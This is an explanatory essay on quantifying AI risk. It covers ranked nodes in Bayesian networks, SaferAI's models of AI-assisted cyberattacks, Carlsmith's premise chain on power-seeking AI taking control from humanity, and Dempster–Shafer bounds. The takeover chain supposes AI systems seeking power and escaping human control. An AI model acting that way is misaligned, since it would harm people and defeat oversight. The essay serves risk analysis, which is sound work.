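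The hidden mean also may not be the right standard. In the last row of the table, 60% of experts give A a 5, compared with 58% for B. But only 77% give A at least a 4, compared with 99% for B. Neither set of ratings dominates the other, so ranking A first depends on distances along the hidden scale, which come from the assumption that experts' views follow a normal distribution. An analyst could stretch or squeeze the hidden scale, change the distribution to match, and predict the same ratings, but B might then have the higher mean.

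The hidden scale's unit is the typical size of a rater's error, not a number of deaths or dollars. Raters can easily distinguish two risks that are three units apart, but one could be twice as harmful as the other or a thousand times as harmful. Hidden values for different factors are no more comparable than the ratings were. To turn hidden values into amounts, raters would have to rate some cases where the amount is known, such as safeguards with a measured failure rate.

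### Ranked nodes

An analyst who has too few ratings to estimate the cut points can choose them instead. *Using Ranked Nodes to Model Qualitative Judgments in Bayesian Networks* (Fenton, Neil and Galan Caballero, 2007) does this for Bayesian networks. These are causal diagrams in which each effect has a table giving the probability of each of its levels for every combination of its causes' levels. If an effect has two causes and all three are rated on five-level scales, the table needs 125 probabilities.

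Engineers at a telecoms company first filled in such a table by hand, to show how the quality of staff and of the process affects the effectiveness of testing. They kept changing earlier entries, and the result made little sense. With medium-quality staff, improving the process from "low" to "high" lowered the most likely effectiveness from "high" to "medium".

Ranked nodes generate the whole table from a few choices:

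1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals, one for each level. With five levels, level 1 runs from 0 to 0.2, level 2 from 0.2 to 0.4, and so on.
2. Represent each cause by a value in its interval, such as the midpoint.
3. Take the weighted mean of the causes.
4. Centre a normal distribution on that mean, cut it off at 0 and 1, and rescale it so that the total probability is 1.
5. Use the area over each interval as the probability of that level of the effect.
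6. Repeat for every combination of causes.

Suppose the effect is how much attackers gain from an AI model, and its causes are attacker uplift and weakness of safeguards. In P these are rated 5 and 2, with midpoints of 0.9 and 0.3. With equal weights their mean is 0.6, the boundary between levels 3 and 4. If the standard deviation is 0.1, level 3 covers the area from two standard deviations below the mean up to the mean, which is 0.5 − 0.023 = 0.477. Attackers' gain therefore has about a 48% chance of being at level 3, 48% at level 4, and 2% at each of levels 2 and 5.

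The full method uses several points across each cause's interval instead of only the midpoint, which lowers the 48% for P to 47%. *Advancing construction of conditional probability tables of Bayesian networks* (Laitila and Virtanen, 2022) explains the method.

The standard deviation sets how loosely the causes determine the effect, and analysts can vary it. At 0.2, the chances are 2% for level 1, 14% each for levels 2 and 5, and 35% each for levels 3 and 4. Uncertainty about a rating also affects these probabilities. If P's uplift is equally likely to be a 4 or a 5 and the standard deviation is 0.1, averaging the table's two rows gives a 9% chance of level 2, 58% of level 3, 32% of level 4 and 1% of level 5.

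The method saves experts much work. With three causes and five levels, they would have to assess 500 probabilities directly, but Laitila and Virtanen count only four numbers for ranked nodes. Fenton and colleagues describe a project in which three experts had each spent a full day on a single table, but needed only half an hour with ranked nodes.

Fenton and colleagues also use ranked nodes to combine experts of different reliability, treating each rating as a noisy reading of the true level. Suppose one expert's ratings have a variance of 0.008 and another's 0.02. If the more reliable expert says 3 and the other says 2, the best estimate is about 0.44, which is in level 3. If they swap ratings, the estimate is about 0.36, in level 2. Someone has to supply the variances or estimate them from past ratings, and the calculation treats the experts' errors as independent.

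### Matching the rule to the causal link

The weighted mean suits causes that can make up for one another. Uplift and weakness of safeguards don't work like that, because an attacker needs both. For such cases Fenton and colleagues offer a weighted minimum. With two causes, X₁ and X₂, it is the smaller of these two values:

(w₁X₁ + X₂) ÷ (w₁ + 1) and (X₁ + w₂X₂) ÷ (w₂ + 1)

If both weights are 1, the result is the ordinary mean, and as the weights grow, it approaches the lower of the two causes' values. The weighted maximum takes the larger value instead, and suits causes that can each produce the effect alone. For example, an AI agent might leak data through either its email account or its web browser, so tightly controlling one does little to prevent a leak if the other is open. Analysts can also mix the plain minimum and maximum.

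The rule decides whether attackers gain more in P or in Q. These results use equal weights for the mean, weights of 5 for the minimum and maximum, and a standard deviation of 0.1:

| Rule | Centre for P | Likeliest levels for P | Centre for Q | Likeliest level for Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | 0.6 | 3 and 4 (48% each) | 0.5 | 3 (68%) |
| Weighted minimum | 0.4 | 2 and 3 (48% each) | 0.5 | 3 (68%) |
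| Weighted maximum | 0.8 | 4 and 5 (49% each) | 0.5 | 3 (68%) |

The weighted minimum fits the causal story best, and it ranks Q higher. Q's response is also weaker, so Q would still rank higher in a second table that combined attackers' gain with weakness of response, as long as worsening either cause increased harm.

Choosing the weights is harder than choosing the rule. In an example from Fenton and colleagues, an expert said that testing needs both good staff and enough effort. Very poor staff making a very high effort would produce results near "very low", while very good staff making very little effort would do slightly better, near "low". Fenton and colleagues used a weighted minimum with weights of 3 for staff and 1 for effort, which gives centres of 0.3 and 0.5, the middle of "low" and of "medium". Both results are one level higher than the expert described. Weights of 10 and 3 would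 give about 0.17 and 0.3, which are much closer.

Laitila and Virtanen say that analysts usually find weights by trial and error, and they propose a more systematic method. Experts name the two most likely levels of the effect when one cause is at its lowest and the others are at their highest, then do the same with that cause at its highest and the others at their lowest. A program then finds the rules and weights that fit their answers.

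For attackers' gain, the extreme cases are high uplift with very strong safeguards, and no uplift with very weak safeguards. If the experts expect level 1 or 2 in both cases, the weighted mean cannot fit their answers, because its centres for the two cases always add up to 1 and so cannot both be below 0.4.

### The price of equal intervals

Ranked nodes bring back the assumption that levels are equally spaced. With the weighted mean, attackers' gain is higher in P than in Q because the distance from level 3 to level 5 counts as twice the distance from level 2 to level 3, though nobody measured either distance. But the assumption and the amount of spread are both written into the method, so a critic can change them and see whether the conclusion holds.

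Fenton and colleagues describe software that hides the numerical scale behind the labels and lets users switch from five levels to seven with one click, so users may not notice that there are intervals to change. Anyone using ranked nodes to compare risks should therefore try unequal intervals as well as different weights and standard deviations.

The method also can't represent every causal relationship. Laitila and Virtanen point out that when all the causes are at the same level, the effect's most likely level must match it. That could be wrong for an attack with many moderately easy steps, because the whole attack might still rarely succeed. The effect's two most likely levels must also be next to each other, which excludes an attack that usually fails but is catastrophic when it works. An analyst can avoid this by adding a yes-or-no variable for whether the attack succeeds and using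 separate settings for each answer.

The most recent direct test is *Semi-Automatic Quantification of Bayesian Networks for Software Decision Support* (Perkusich, Nunes and colleagues, 2026), which compared ranked nodes with the weighted sum algorithm. In that algorithm, experts give full probabilities for some combinations of causes and a formula fills in the rest. The researchers built two networks to help one organisation choose product features and screen designs. Experts said in advance which result they expected in each of 15 scenarios. Ranked nodes matched the experts' expectations in 8 scenarios, and the weighted sum algorithm matched them in 13.

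Both methods placed the organisation's actual choices near the top of their rankings, but they often gave very different probabilities. Perkusich and colleagues measured the gap by total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move between levels to turn one result into the other. The median gap was about 30% for features and 34% for designs, and the gap for one design was 89%. Replacing the weighted mean with the weighted minimum for P moves 48% of the probability. Ranked nodes may therefore be good enough for a shortlist, but a claim that level 5 has a 2% chance needs much better support than a default table.

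Engineers have used ranked nodes for software defects and the reliability of electronic components, but AI risk assessors have made little use of them. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) write in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that even Bayesian networks in general remain underexplored in AI risk management. They propose using them to judge when AI makes cyberattacks intolerably dangerous, and expect most variables to have only a few levels. Ranked nodes could provide a first draft of the networks' probability tables. The developer could then find the entries that affect the result most and ask experts to assess those directly.

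## Replacing ratings with probability distributions

Experts can also estimate quantities directly instead of rating them. They give a range for the number of attacks they expect in a year, the share that succeed and the harm a successful attack does. A computer then combines the ranges. The result is in dollars or deaths, so no one has to convert ratings into amounts.

### From a rating to a question with an answer

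The first job is to replace each factor with a question that somebody could in principle check. For scenario P, a team might ask these three:

| Question | Closest factor in the scored model | Invented 90% range for P |
|---|---|---|
| How many serious attempts will there be in a year? | None | 20 to 200 |
| What share of attempts will succeed? | Weakness of safeguards | 1% to 10% |
| How much will a successful attack cost? | Weakness of response | $100,000 to $1 million |

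Attacker uplift is now the difference between the answers with the AI model and without it, rather than a separate number, because the model could draw in more attackers, help more of them succeed or let them do more damage. The first question also covers the number of attempts, which the ratings left out.

An estimate needs a careful definition of what is being counted. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, researchers at SaferAI estimated how often ransomware groups attack. One of their sources reported 493 million attempts in 2022, or about 160,000 for each person the researchers thought was involved. That figure probably included every scan or phishing email. The researchers counted only attempts to exploit a weakness in a particular system, and settled on 200 a year for a group of ten people.

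Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, ask experts to answer each question with a most likely value and the two ends of a range. Experts can also say how confident they are that the truth lies inside the range, and the analyst adjusts the range accordingly. If an expert is only 70% sure of a tenfold range, the matching 90% range is about 39-fold, assuming a lognormal distribution (one whose logarithm follows a normal distribution).

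A Monte Carlo simulation combines the answers by repeatedly drawing one value from each range and multiplying the three. If Q's attacks were four times as likely to succeed as P's but did half the damage, Q would have the larger annual loss in about 66% of draws. With ratings, the same comparison put Q ahead in every draw under one choice of codes and P ahead in every draw under another.

### How multiplication widens a range

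Each range for P is tenfold, but the range for the annual loss is much wider. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, a tenfold range has a width of 1. For independent lognormal factors, the squares of the widths add up, so three tenfold factors give a width of √3, or about 1.73, which is a 54-fold range. If the factors always rise and fall together, the widths add up to 3, which is a 1,000-fold range.

| Correlation between each pair of logarithms | 90% range for P's annual loss | High end ÷ low end | Mean |
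|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $86,000 to $4.6 million | 54 | $1.3 million |
| 0.5 | $38,000 to $10.6 million | 281 | $2.8 million |
| 1 | $20,000 to $20 million | 1,000 | $5.7 million |

The median is about $630,000 in every row. The mean is higher because a few draws with very large losses pull it up. It rises with the correlation because large values then tend to occur together. An analyst who used the product of the three medians as the expected loss would underestimate it by half in the first row and by almost nine-tenths in the last.

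### SaferAI's nine attack scenarios

SaferAI published the most detailed AI risk models of this kind in December 2025, covering nine types of cyberattack. The attackers range from OC1, a hobbyist with a few days and up to $1,000, to OC5, a government's top-priority operation. The last column shows whether the estimated annual loss rose or fell when attackers used the best AI of October 2025.

| Attacker | Attack | Estimated loss with AI |
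|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing and redirected invoices | Higher |
| OC2 | Data theft using purchased passwords | Higher |
| OC2 | Stealing access and selling it to other criminals | Higher |
| OC3 | Flooding a service with traffic until it fails | Higher |
| OC3 | Ransomware against a smaller firm | Higher |
| OC3 | Ransomware against a large firm | Lower |
| OC4 | Sabotage of smaller infrastructure | Higher |
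| OC4 | Sabotage of large infrastructure | Higher |
| OC5 | Espionage | Lower |

In each model, the annual loss is the number of attackers, times the attacks per attacker, times the chance of success, times the damage per success. To get the chance of success, SaferAI splits an attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what hackers do, such as getting in, gaining administrator rights and moving to other machines. Experts estimate the chance of each step given that the previous one worked, and these chances are multiplied together.

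The researchers began with a baseline in which attackers get no useful help from AI. For ransomware against smaller firms, their most likely values were 10 groups, 200 attacks per group, a 6.4% chance of success and $0.8 million in damage per successful attack. Multiplied together, these give about $102 million in damage a year.

The figure of 10 groups rests on a series of judgements. SaferAI guessed that the main ransomware services had 700 affiliates and that about 200 of those were groups of the right size. It then assumed that 40% of these groups targeted smaller firms, that 40% of those both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of the groups meeting both conditions got in through a software flaw. It set several of these shares low at once to get the low end of the range, 1 group, and set them high to get the high end, 40 groups. This makes sense if errors in the shares are correlated,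 but a 90% range should be narrower if they are independent.

The 200 attacks per group is a compromise between three estimates: 150 from the time an attack takes, 350 from court cases and reports of successful attacks, and 400 from the income a group would need to stay motivated. The last two assumed that 10% of attacks succeed, but SaferAI's own steps multiply to 6.4%. At that rate, those estimates become about 550 and 625, both above 500, the top of SaferAI's range. Readers can find this mistake because SaferAI published its reasoning. The reasoning also shows that two factors can be linked through the evidence for them. If the number of attempts is estimated from successful attacks, a lower success rate implies more attempts.

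### From a benchmark score to a risk factor

The next step is to estimate how AI changes each number. SaferAI used two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team took, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. The researchers picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each and asked experts to estimate the risk factor if attackers had an AI system that could complete a given task and all the easier ones.

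They tied each factor to only one benchmark, and some of the pairings are weak. For example, they used Cybench for the size of ransom payments because it includes cryptography puzzles, but acknowledged that payments may have little to do with either benchmark.

The model uses a Bayesian network with the benchmark scores at the top. Each risk factor has a probability distribution that depends on one of those scores. The researchers used beta distributions, which stay between 0 and 1, for probabilities. For quantities, they used PERT distributions, whose mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. For example, if the number of groups is between 1 and 40 and is most likely 10, the mean is 13.5.

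Each simulation draw uses the same expert's answers for every factor, which keeps each person's high or low estimates together. The model still treats the errors in a single expert's answers as independent.

### Two panels, one human and one simulated

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each gave 50 sets of estimates for one scenario, ransomware against smaller firms. They answered alone, discussed their reasons in a workshop led by skilled forecasters, and then answered again. According to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's summary of the project, this took eight weeks and cost $10,000.

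The experts differed in how well they judged their own uncertainty. An expert whose answers are far from everyone else's has reason to give a wide range. The correlation between an expert's distance from the group and the width of their ranges averaged 0.38, but varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert gave an estimate for the case with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline.

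For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five specialists. On the scenario that both panels estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The humans also expected a much larger increase in total risk, in places more than ten times as large.

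*Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues that panels simulated by language models could make structured estimates cheap enough to use widely, because the models have absorbed much of the technical literature that experts rely on. SaferAI's comparison supports this for probabilities but not for quantities.

### What raised the estimates, and what made them uncertain

The estimated loss rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose most for phishing, where the simulated experts expected AI to write personalized emails and research the victims. The increase came mainly from AI bringing in more attackers in some scenarios, and from it making attacks more successful or more damaging in others. The number of attacks per attacker was never the biggest contributor.

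The two falls are partly a product of the method. The simulated experts thought AI tools could slow skilled attackers down, but they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers the mean even if the most likely value stays the same. If a PERT range narrows from 1 to 40 down to 5 to 15, with 10 still the most likely value, the mean drops from 13.5 to 10. A reader could mistake this drop for evidence that AI reduces the risk.

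These are the simulated panel's estimates for ransomware against smaller firms, with the AI of late 2025:

| Factor | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 3.7 | 12 | 58 | 16 |
| Attacks per group per year | 71 | 215 | 588 | 8 |
| Chance of success | 0.4% | 1.6% | 15% | 34 |
| Recovery cost per attack | $0.28 million | $0.70 million | $1.84 million | 7 |
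| Total annual loss, including ransoms | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion | 199 |

The rule for independent lognormal factors gives a range of about 200-fold for the first four rows, almost the same as the simulation's. If the four factors moved together, the range would be about 29,000-fold. On this rough measure, the chance of success accounts for about 45% of the spread and the number of groups for another 27%. Across all nine scenarios, SaferAI found that the four factors contributed similar amounts and knowing any one of them would leave most of the uncertainty.

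Multiplying the best guesses for each step in a long chain can overstate the overall chance of success. Nine of the attack's steps can fail. Multiplying the most likely chance of success for each gives 11%, but the most likely value for the whole chain is 1.6%, because most draws include at least one or two steps with a low chance of success.

For an AI system that could solve every task in both benchmarks, the most likely loss rises to $196 million and the 95th percentile to $2.9 billion. The range is wider in dollars but narrower in relative terms, at 96-fold. In the human experts' estimates, extreme losses instead became more prominent as the AI improved. That seems more sensible, since the experts knew less about systems that did not yet exist.

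The models can also show which steps hold attackers back most. Without AI, gaining administrator rights was a bigger obstacle than moving between machines. With the AI of late 2025, the order reversed, so a defender who had planned around the old bottleneck might want to reconsider. This kind of result depends only on the relative size of the steps, which may be more reliable than the dollar totals. SaferAI itself advises against using the exact figures for decisions.

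### Invented precision and missing paths

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 specialists discussed models like these. One problem it describes is the assumption that factors are independent. Most current models make this assumption, although an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Estimating the correlations between factors is a lot of work, because five factors have 10 pairs and ten factors have 45. Poor estimates of 45 correlations could add more error than they remove.

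Many participants doubted that more detail would help while data are so sparse. A model with forty detailed steps looks more accurate than one with four, but its result may depend heavily on guesses that nobody can check. Comparing the model with past outcomes could expose bad guesses, but few such outcomes are available.

Each model also covers only a few scenarios, so their total is closer to a minimum than to a best estimate. Jackson and colleagues think this is acceptable for comparing safety measures but not for showing that a system is safe. The models are also static, whereas real attackers and defenders respond to each other. SaferAI assumes that defences stay the same as AI improves and that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system. Under the second assumption, P's strong safeguards would make no difference. Adding a factor for the chance that attackers get past the safeguards,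 as SaferAI suggests, would fix this.

Language models used as experts are built in the same way as the systems whose danger they estimate, so the method is circular, and giving one model five personas doesn't remove its blind spots.

The workshop's main suggestion is to build several models with different assumptions and compare them. Two models' estimates of the annual loss might differ by a factor of ten, yet both might show that measure A prevents more harm than B, and B more than C. Jackson and colleagues consider a shared ranking useful even when the amounts differ. Probability distributions may therefore support the same kind of conclusion as ratings, but with assumptions that people can test one at a time.

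Numbers that turn out to be wrong can still be useful. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* gives the example of the first large study of nuclear reactor risk, in 1975, whose estimates drew so much criticism that the US regulator partly rejected them four years later. But the study had found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures regulators worried about, and the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 began with such events. Murray and colleagues add that a prediction that damages will rise tenfold is easier to disprove than a prediction that they will rise "significantly".

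### Chains of premises about AI catastrophe

People have used the same method to estimate how likely AI is to permanently take control away from humanity. The best-known example is the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which breaks the question into six premises and gives each one a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Carlsmith's estimate in 2021 |
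|---|---|
| By 2070, people can afford to build AI systems that plan and act strategically at a high level | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Building systems that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses control | 40% |
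| That loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The six numbers multiply to about 5%. Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. Interactive versions of the chain now let users enter a range for each premise, as SaferAI's experts do.

Some forecasters conclude from such ranges that we probably live in a low-risk world, and that people who multiply their best guesses overestimate the danger. Every premise has to hold for the catastrophe to happen, so a single low probability is enough to make the risk small, and most combinations of plausible values include at least one.

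To test this, suppose a simpler chain has six premises. The true probability of each is equally likely to be 30% or 90%, independently of the others, so it averages 60%.

| Premises at 90% | Share of cases | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.6% | 53% |
| 5 | 9.4% | 18% |
| 4 | 23.4% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 31.3% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 23.4% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 9.4% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 1.6% | 0.07% |

The median is 2.0%, and the risk is 2.0% or lower in about two-thirds of cases, so the forecasters are right that low-risk worlds are more common. But the mean is 4.7%, the same result as ignoring the uncertainty and multiplying six factors of 60%. This is because the mean of a product of independent factors equals the product of their means. Uncertainty therefore lowers the median but doesn't change the overall chance of catastrophe. More than half of the 4.7% mean comes from the top two rows, although they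 cover only 11% of cases.

If the premises' probabilities are not independent, uncertainty about them can raise the estimated risk. For example, if the six premises are equally likely to be all at 90% or all at 30%, the chance of catastrophe is 53% in the first case and 0.07% in the second, for an average of 27%.

Mixing different people's survey answers can hide much of the risk that pessimists see, because people who are pessimistic about one premise are often pessimistic about the next. Suppose half of a panel gives every premise 90% and the other half gives every premise 30%. An analyst who combines one person's answer to the first premise with another person's answer to the second, and so on, will get an average of 4.7%. Keeping each person's answers together, as SaferAI does, gives 27%.

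### Which number to use for a decision

When the aim is to minimise expected loss, the mean probability is the right number to use. Suppose a safety programme would certainly prevent the catastrophe, at a cost equal to 3% of the loss. A government that used the median of 2.0% would reject the programme. But the mean, which averages over everything the government doesn't know, is 4.7%, so the programme is worth its cost.

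The rest of the distribution still matters because it determines the value of learning more. If researchers first found out the true probability of all six premises, the government would pay for the programme only in the top three rows of the table, about a third of cases. Its average cost, counting both the programme and the remaining risk, would fall from 3% of the loss to about 1.8%. Research that settled the question in time would therefore be worth up to 1.2% of the loss.

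Uncertainty can push the median risk below or above the mean, depending on how the analyst frames the question. Carlsmith's chain treats safety as the default and asks what has to go wrong. Someone who thinks catastrophe is the default would list what has to go right, such as developers solving a technical problem, noticing their mistakes and resisting pressure to release a dangerous system. With six such conditions and the same probabilities as before, the mean chance of survival is 4.7% and the median is 2.0%. The median risk of catastrophe is then 98%, higher than the mean of 95%, so the same uncertainty now makes high-risk worlds more common than low-risk ones.

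Either list can bias the estimate. A chain of things that must go wrong describes one path to catastrophe, and there may be others. If a catastrophe could happen in five independent ways, each with a 4.7% chance, the total chance would be 21%. Carlsmith's fourth premise includes $1 trillion in damage, but AI systems might gain power quietly, without causing that damage, as people hand over more and more decisions to them. A list of things that must go right can leave out second chances, such as a smaller accident that leads governments to act.

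### Asking about the outcome directly

An alternative is to describe the situation to experts and ask them for the final number. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 general forecasters on the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI systems reached several stated capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, expected deaths would rise from 300 to 1,500 a year.

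In the comments on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a reader argues that cybersecurity experts would also give better estimates if SaferAI asked them directly about annual damage. Many more people would attempt attacks if they became very profitable, and severe losses would lead firms to spend more on defence and might lead governments to step in. Experts can account for these reactions when they estimate the total, but SaferAI's formula can't.

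SaferAI replies that its experts found narrow questions easier. It also cites a textbook that refers to three studies in which breaking a question down improved the answers. The studies date from 1988 to 1996, and SaferAI accepts that they may not apply to its models. It is also unsure whether the gain from better answers outweighs the error from combining them. Unlike a single total, a model shows a developer which step the risk comes from, and so what to fix.

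SaferAI also said that experts agree more easily on narrow questions. The reader considers this a bad reason to prefer narrow questions, because people who agree on every step but not on the total must disagree about how the steps fit together, and that disagreement is hidden when the organisers choose the model. SaferAI answers that people who give different totals may have different scenarios in mind. Both explanations could be true of the same panel. The organisers could find out by showing each expert the total that their own answers imply and asking whether they believe it.

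*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* uses both approaches for worms, which are programs that spread between machines on their own. It combines past cases, a model of attackers' abilities and motives, and a small survey about the outcome. It concludes that if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers write elite-level exploits, worms that destroy data would plausibly cause billions of dollars in extra damage a year. If that capability became widely available, the survey's median estimate of total damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

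Nobody has tested whether detailed models or direct estimates are more accurate for AI risks, and such a test may never be possible for catastrophes. SaferAI wants to check its detailed models against direct estimates, but has not had the time or the money to pay experts for both. If a model gave $100 million a year and the same experts directly estimated $1 billion, the team would know to look for a missing path or a badly estimated step before relying on either figure.

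## Using bounds when a single probability cannot be justified

When a detailed model and the experts' direct estimate differ tenfold, a team may have no good reason to choose either figure. A single number between them would be just as hard to defend. The team can instead work out the lowest and highest values its evidence allows and carry both through the calculation.

### Belief and plausibility

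Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, recommends this approach in a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. Lohn explains it with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank, and has no idea what is on the other three. There are three reasonable answers to how likely a star is:

- Belief in a star is 1/6, because only one of the six sides definitely has a star.
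- Plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen sides could have stars too.
- A single estimate is 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star. This assumes that the unseen sides are like the visible ones.

Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim. Plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it. The gap between them, here 3/6, is ignorance, and turning the die over would remove it.

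Both measures come from Dempster–Shafer theory, which lets us assign weight to a set of outcomes without dividing that weight among them. *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Sentz and Ferson, 2002) defines belief in a claim as the total weight on sets that guarantee it, and plausibility as the total weight on sets compatible with it. For the die, "star" has weight 1/6, "blank" has 2/6, and "star or blank" has 3/6.

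Sentz and Ferson describe a system failure that component A, B or C could have caused. An expert gives A a probability of 0.3 and knows nothing about B and C. A conventional analysis might split the remaining 0.7 equally, which gives B and C a precise 0.35 each with no evidence about either. Assigning the 0.7 to "B or C" instead gives B a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.7.

### Two more questions for experts

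Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking how probable an AI catastrophe is, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that it will happen and that it won't. These two strengths and the remaining ignorance add up to 1. Lohn calculates the probability by dividing the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe by the combined strength of the evidence for and against, leaving out the ignorance.

In a forecasting study that Lohn discusses, a "concerned" group put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 25%, and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. Nobody asked them the extra questions, but Lohn gives examples of answers that would fit:

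| Group | Evidence for (belief) | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned, no ignorance | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Concerned, great ignorance | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.25 | 0.9985 |
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.5005 |

In the last two rows, the groups have the same belief in extinction although their probabilities differ by a factor of 250. They would disagree only about how much evidence there is against it. A related study found that the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, which suggests to Lohn that the groups treated ignorance differently. Measuring that difference would require asking the extra questions.

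Lohn's formula for probability works badly when ignorance is large. If an expert assigns 0.25 to evidence for a catastrophe, 0 to evidence against it and 0.75 to ignorance, the formula gives a probability of 100%. Splitting the ignorance equally between the two outcomes gives 62.5%. In the table's second row, an equal split raises the probability from 25% to about 50%. When ignorance is large, the single number depends mostly on how the analyst handles it, which is a good reason to report the bounds as well.

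### Bounds in a causal chain

Suppose attackers have a 50% to 70% chance of getting past an AI model's safeguards, and a successful attacker has a 60% to 80% chance of causing serious harm. Multiplying the lower bounds gives 30% and multiplying the upper bounds gives 56%, so the chance of serious harm per attempt is between 30% and 56%. This is correct even if the steps are related, because the second range assumes that the first step worked.

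If experts estimate the probability of each step without considering the others, multiplying their estimates is correct only when the steps are independent. Suppose an attack succeeds only if a filter misses it and a monitoring team reacts too late. Across all attempts, the filter misses 60% and the team is too late for 70%. If the failures are independent, both happen in 42% of attempts. If we don't know whether they are independent, we can only say that both happen in 30% to 60% of attempts. The lower bound is 30% because 60% and 70% add up to 130%, so the failures must overlap in at least 30% of attempts. The upper bound is 60% because the filter misses only 60%.

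These are the Fréchet limits. For two events with probabilities a and b, they are:

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ probability of both ≤ min(a, b)

Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, explain that nobody can narrow this range without information about how the events are related. Even knowing the direction of the relationship helps:

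| Relationship between the two failures | Chance of both |
|---|---|
| Independent | 42% |
| Unknown | 30% to 60% |
| Positive or none | 42% to 60% |
| Negative or none | 30% to 42% |

Assuming independence is especially risky for layers of protection. If two safeguards each fail 10% of the time, a developer who assumes independence will expect both to fail together 1% of the time. The true figure could be as high as 10%, for example if the same trick defeats both. Ferson and colleagues note that in engineering, failures with a common cause often outnumber random ones.

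The limits also widen as a chain gets longer. When six steps each have a 90% chance of success, the chance that all six succeed is 53% if the steps are independent, but anywhere from 40% to 90% if their relationship is unknown. At 60% per step, independence gives 4.7%, and the limits are 0% and 60%.

When any one of several events is enough to cause harm, the chance of harm is at least the largest of their individual probabilities and at most the sum of those probabilities. In the earlier example of five routes to catastrophe with a 4.7% chance each, the bounds are 4.7% and 23.5%. Assuming independence gives 21%, which could greatly overstate the risk but understate it only slightly.

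Bounds can come out too wide when an input appears more than once in a formula. For example, if two independent events have probabilities a and b, the chance that at least one happens is a + b − ab, or equivalently 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). If both probabilities are between 0.2 and 0.4, the second version gives 0.36 to 0.64. Putting the bounds into the first version one operation at a time gives 0.24 to 0.76, because it treats each input as high in one place and low in another.

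### Probability boxes

A quantity such as the cost of an attack needs more than one pair of bounds. A probability box gives a lower and an upper bound on the chance of exceeding every possible amount, so it contains all the distributions that fit between two curves. These are three points from an invented box for the cost of a successful attack:

| Cost above | Lowest chance | Highest chance |
|---|---|---|
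| $100,000 | 80% | 95% |
| $1 million | 30% | 60% |
| $10 million | 2% | 15% |

These points imply an average cost of at least $530,000. They set no upper limit on the average, because they don't limit how far the cost can exceed $10 million. If the cost can never exceed $100 million, the average is at most about $20 million. About three-quarters of that upper limit comes from the 15% chance of a cost above $10 million, so the team should first look for better evidence about costs in that range.

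A team can start building a probability box with very little information. If it knows only that costs average $1 million and are never negative, the chance of a cost of $10 million or more is at most 10%. A Monte Carlo simulation would need a full distribution, and Ferson (1996), in *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, points out that analysts who lack the data for one have to make assumptions instead. However, a box doesn't show which of the distributions inside it are more likely.

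### Combining sources that disagree

Dempster's rule merges evidence from independent sources in three steps:

1. Pair every set that the first source gives weight to with every set from the second, and multiply their weights.
2. Assign each product to the outcomes that both sets allow.
3. Discard the products of contradictory pairs, and scale up the rest until they add up to 1.

Yager's rule, a common alternative, counts the contradictory products as ignorance instead of discarding them. Lohn applies both rules to two experts who are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe:

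| What the experts mean by the rest | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Evidence against | Dempster's | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Evidence against | Yager's | 0.03 | 0.32 |

The 4.2% is lower than either expert's figure because Dempster's rule treats the experts as having separate evidence against a catastrophe. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer if both experts started at 50% and separate evidence lowered their estimates to 15% and 20%. If both had started at 1% and separate evidence had raised their estimates to those figures, Bayes' theorem would give 81%. For experts who have read the same evidence, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, a kind of geometric average, which would give about 17%.

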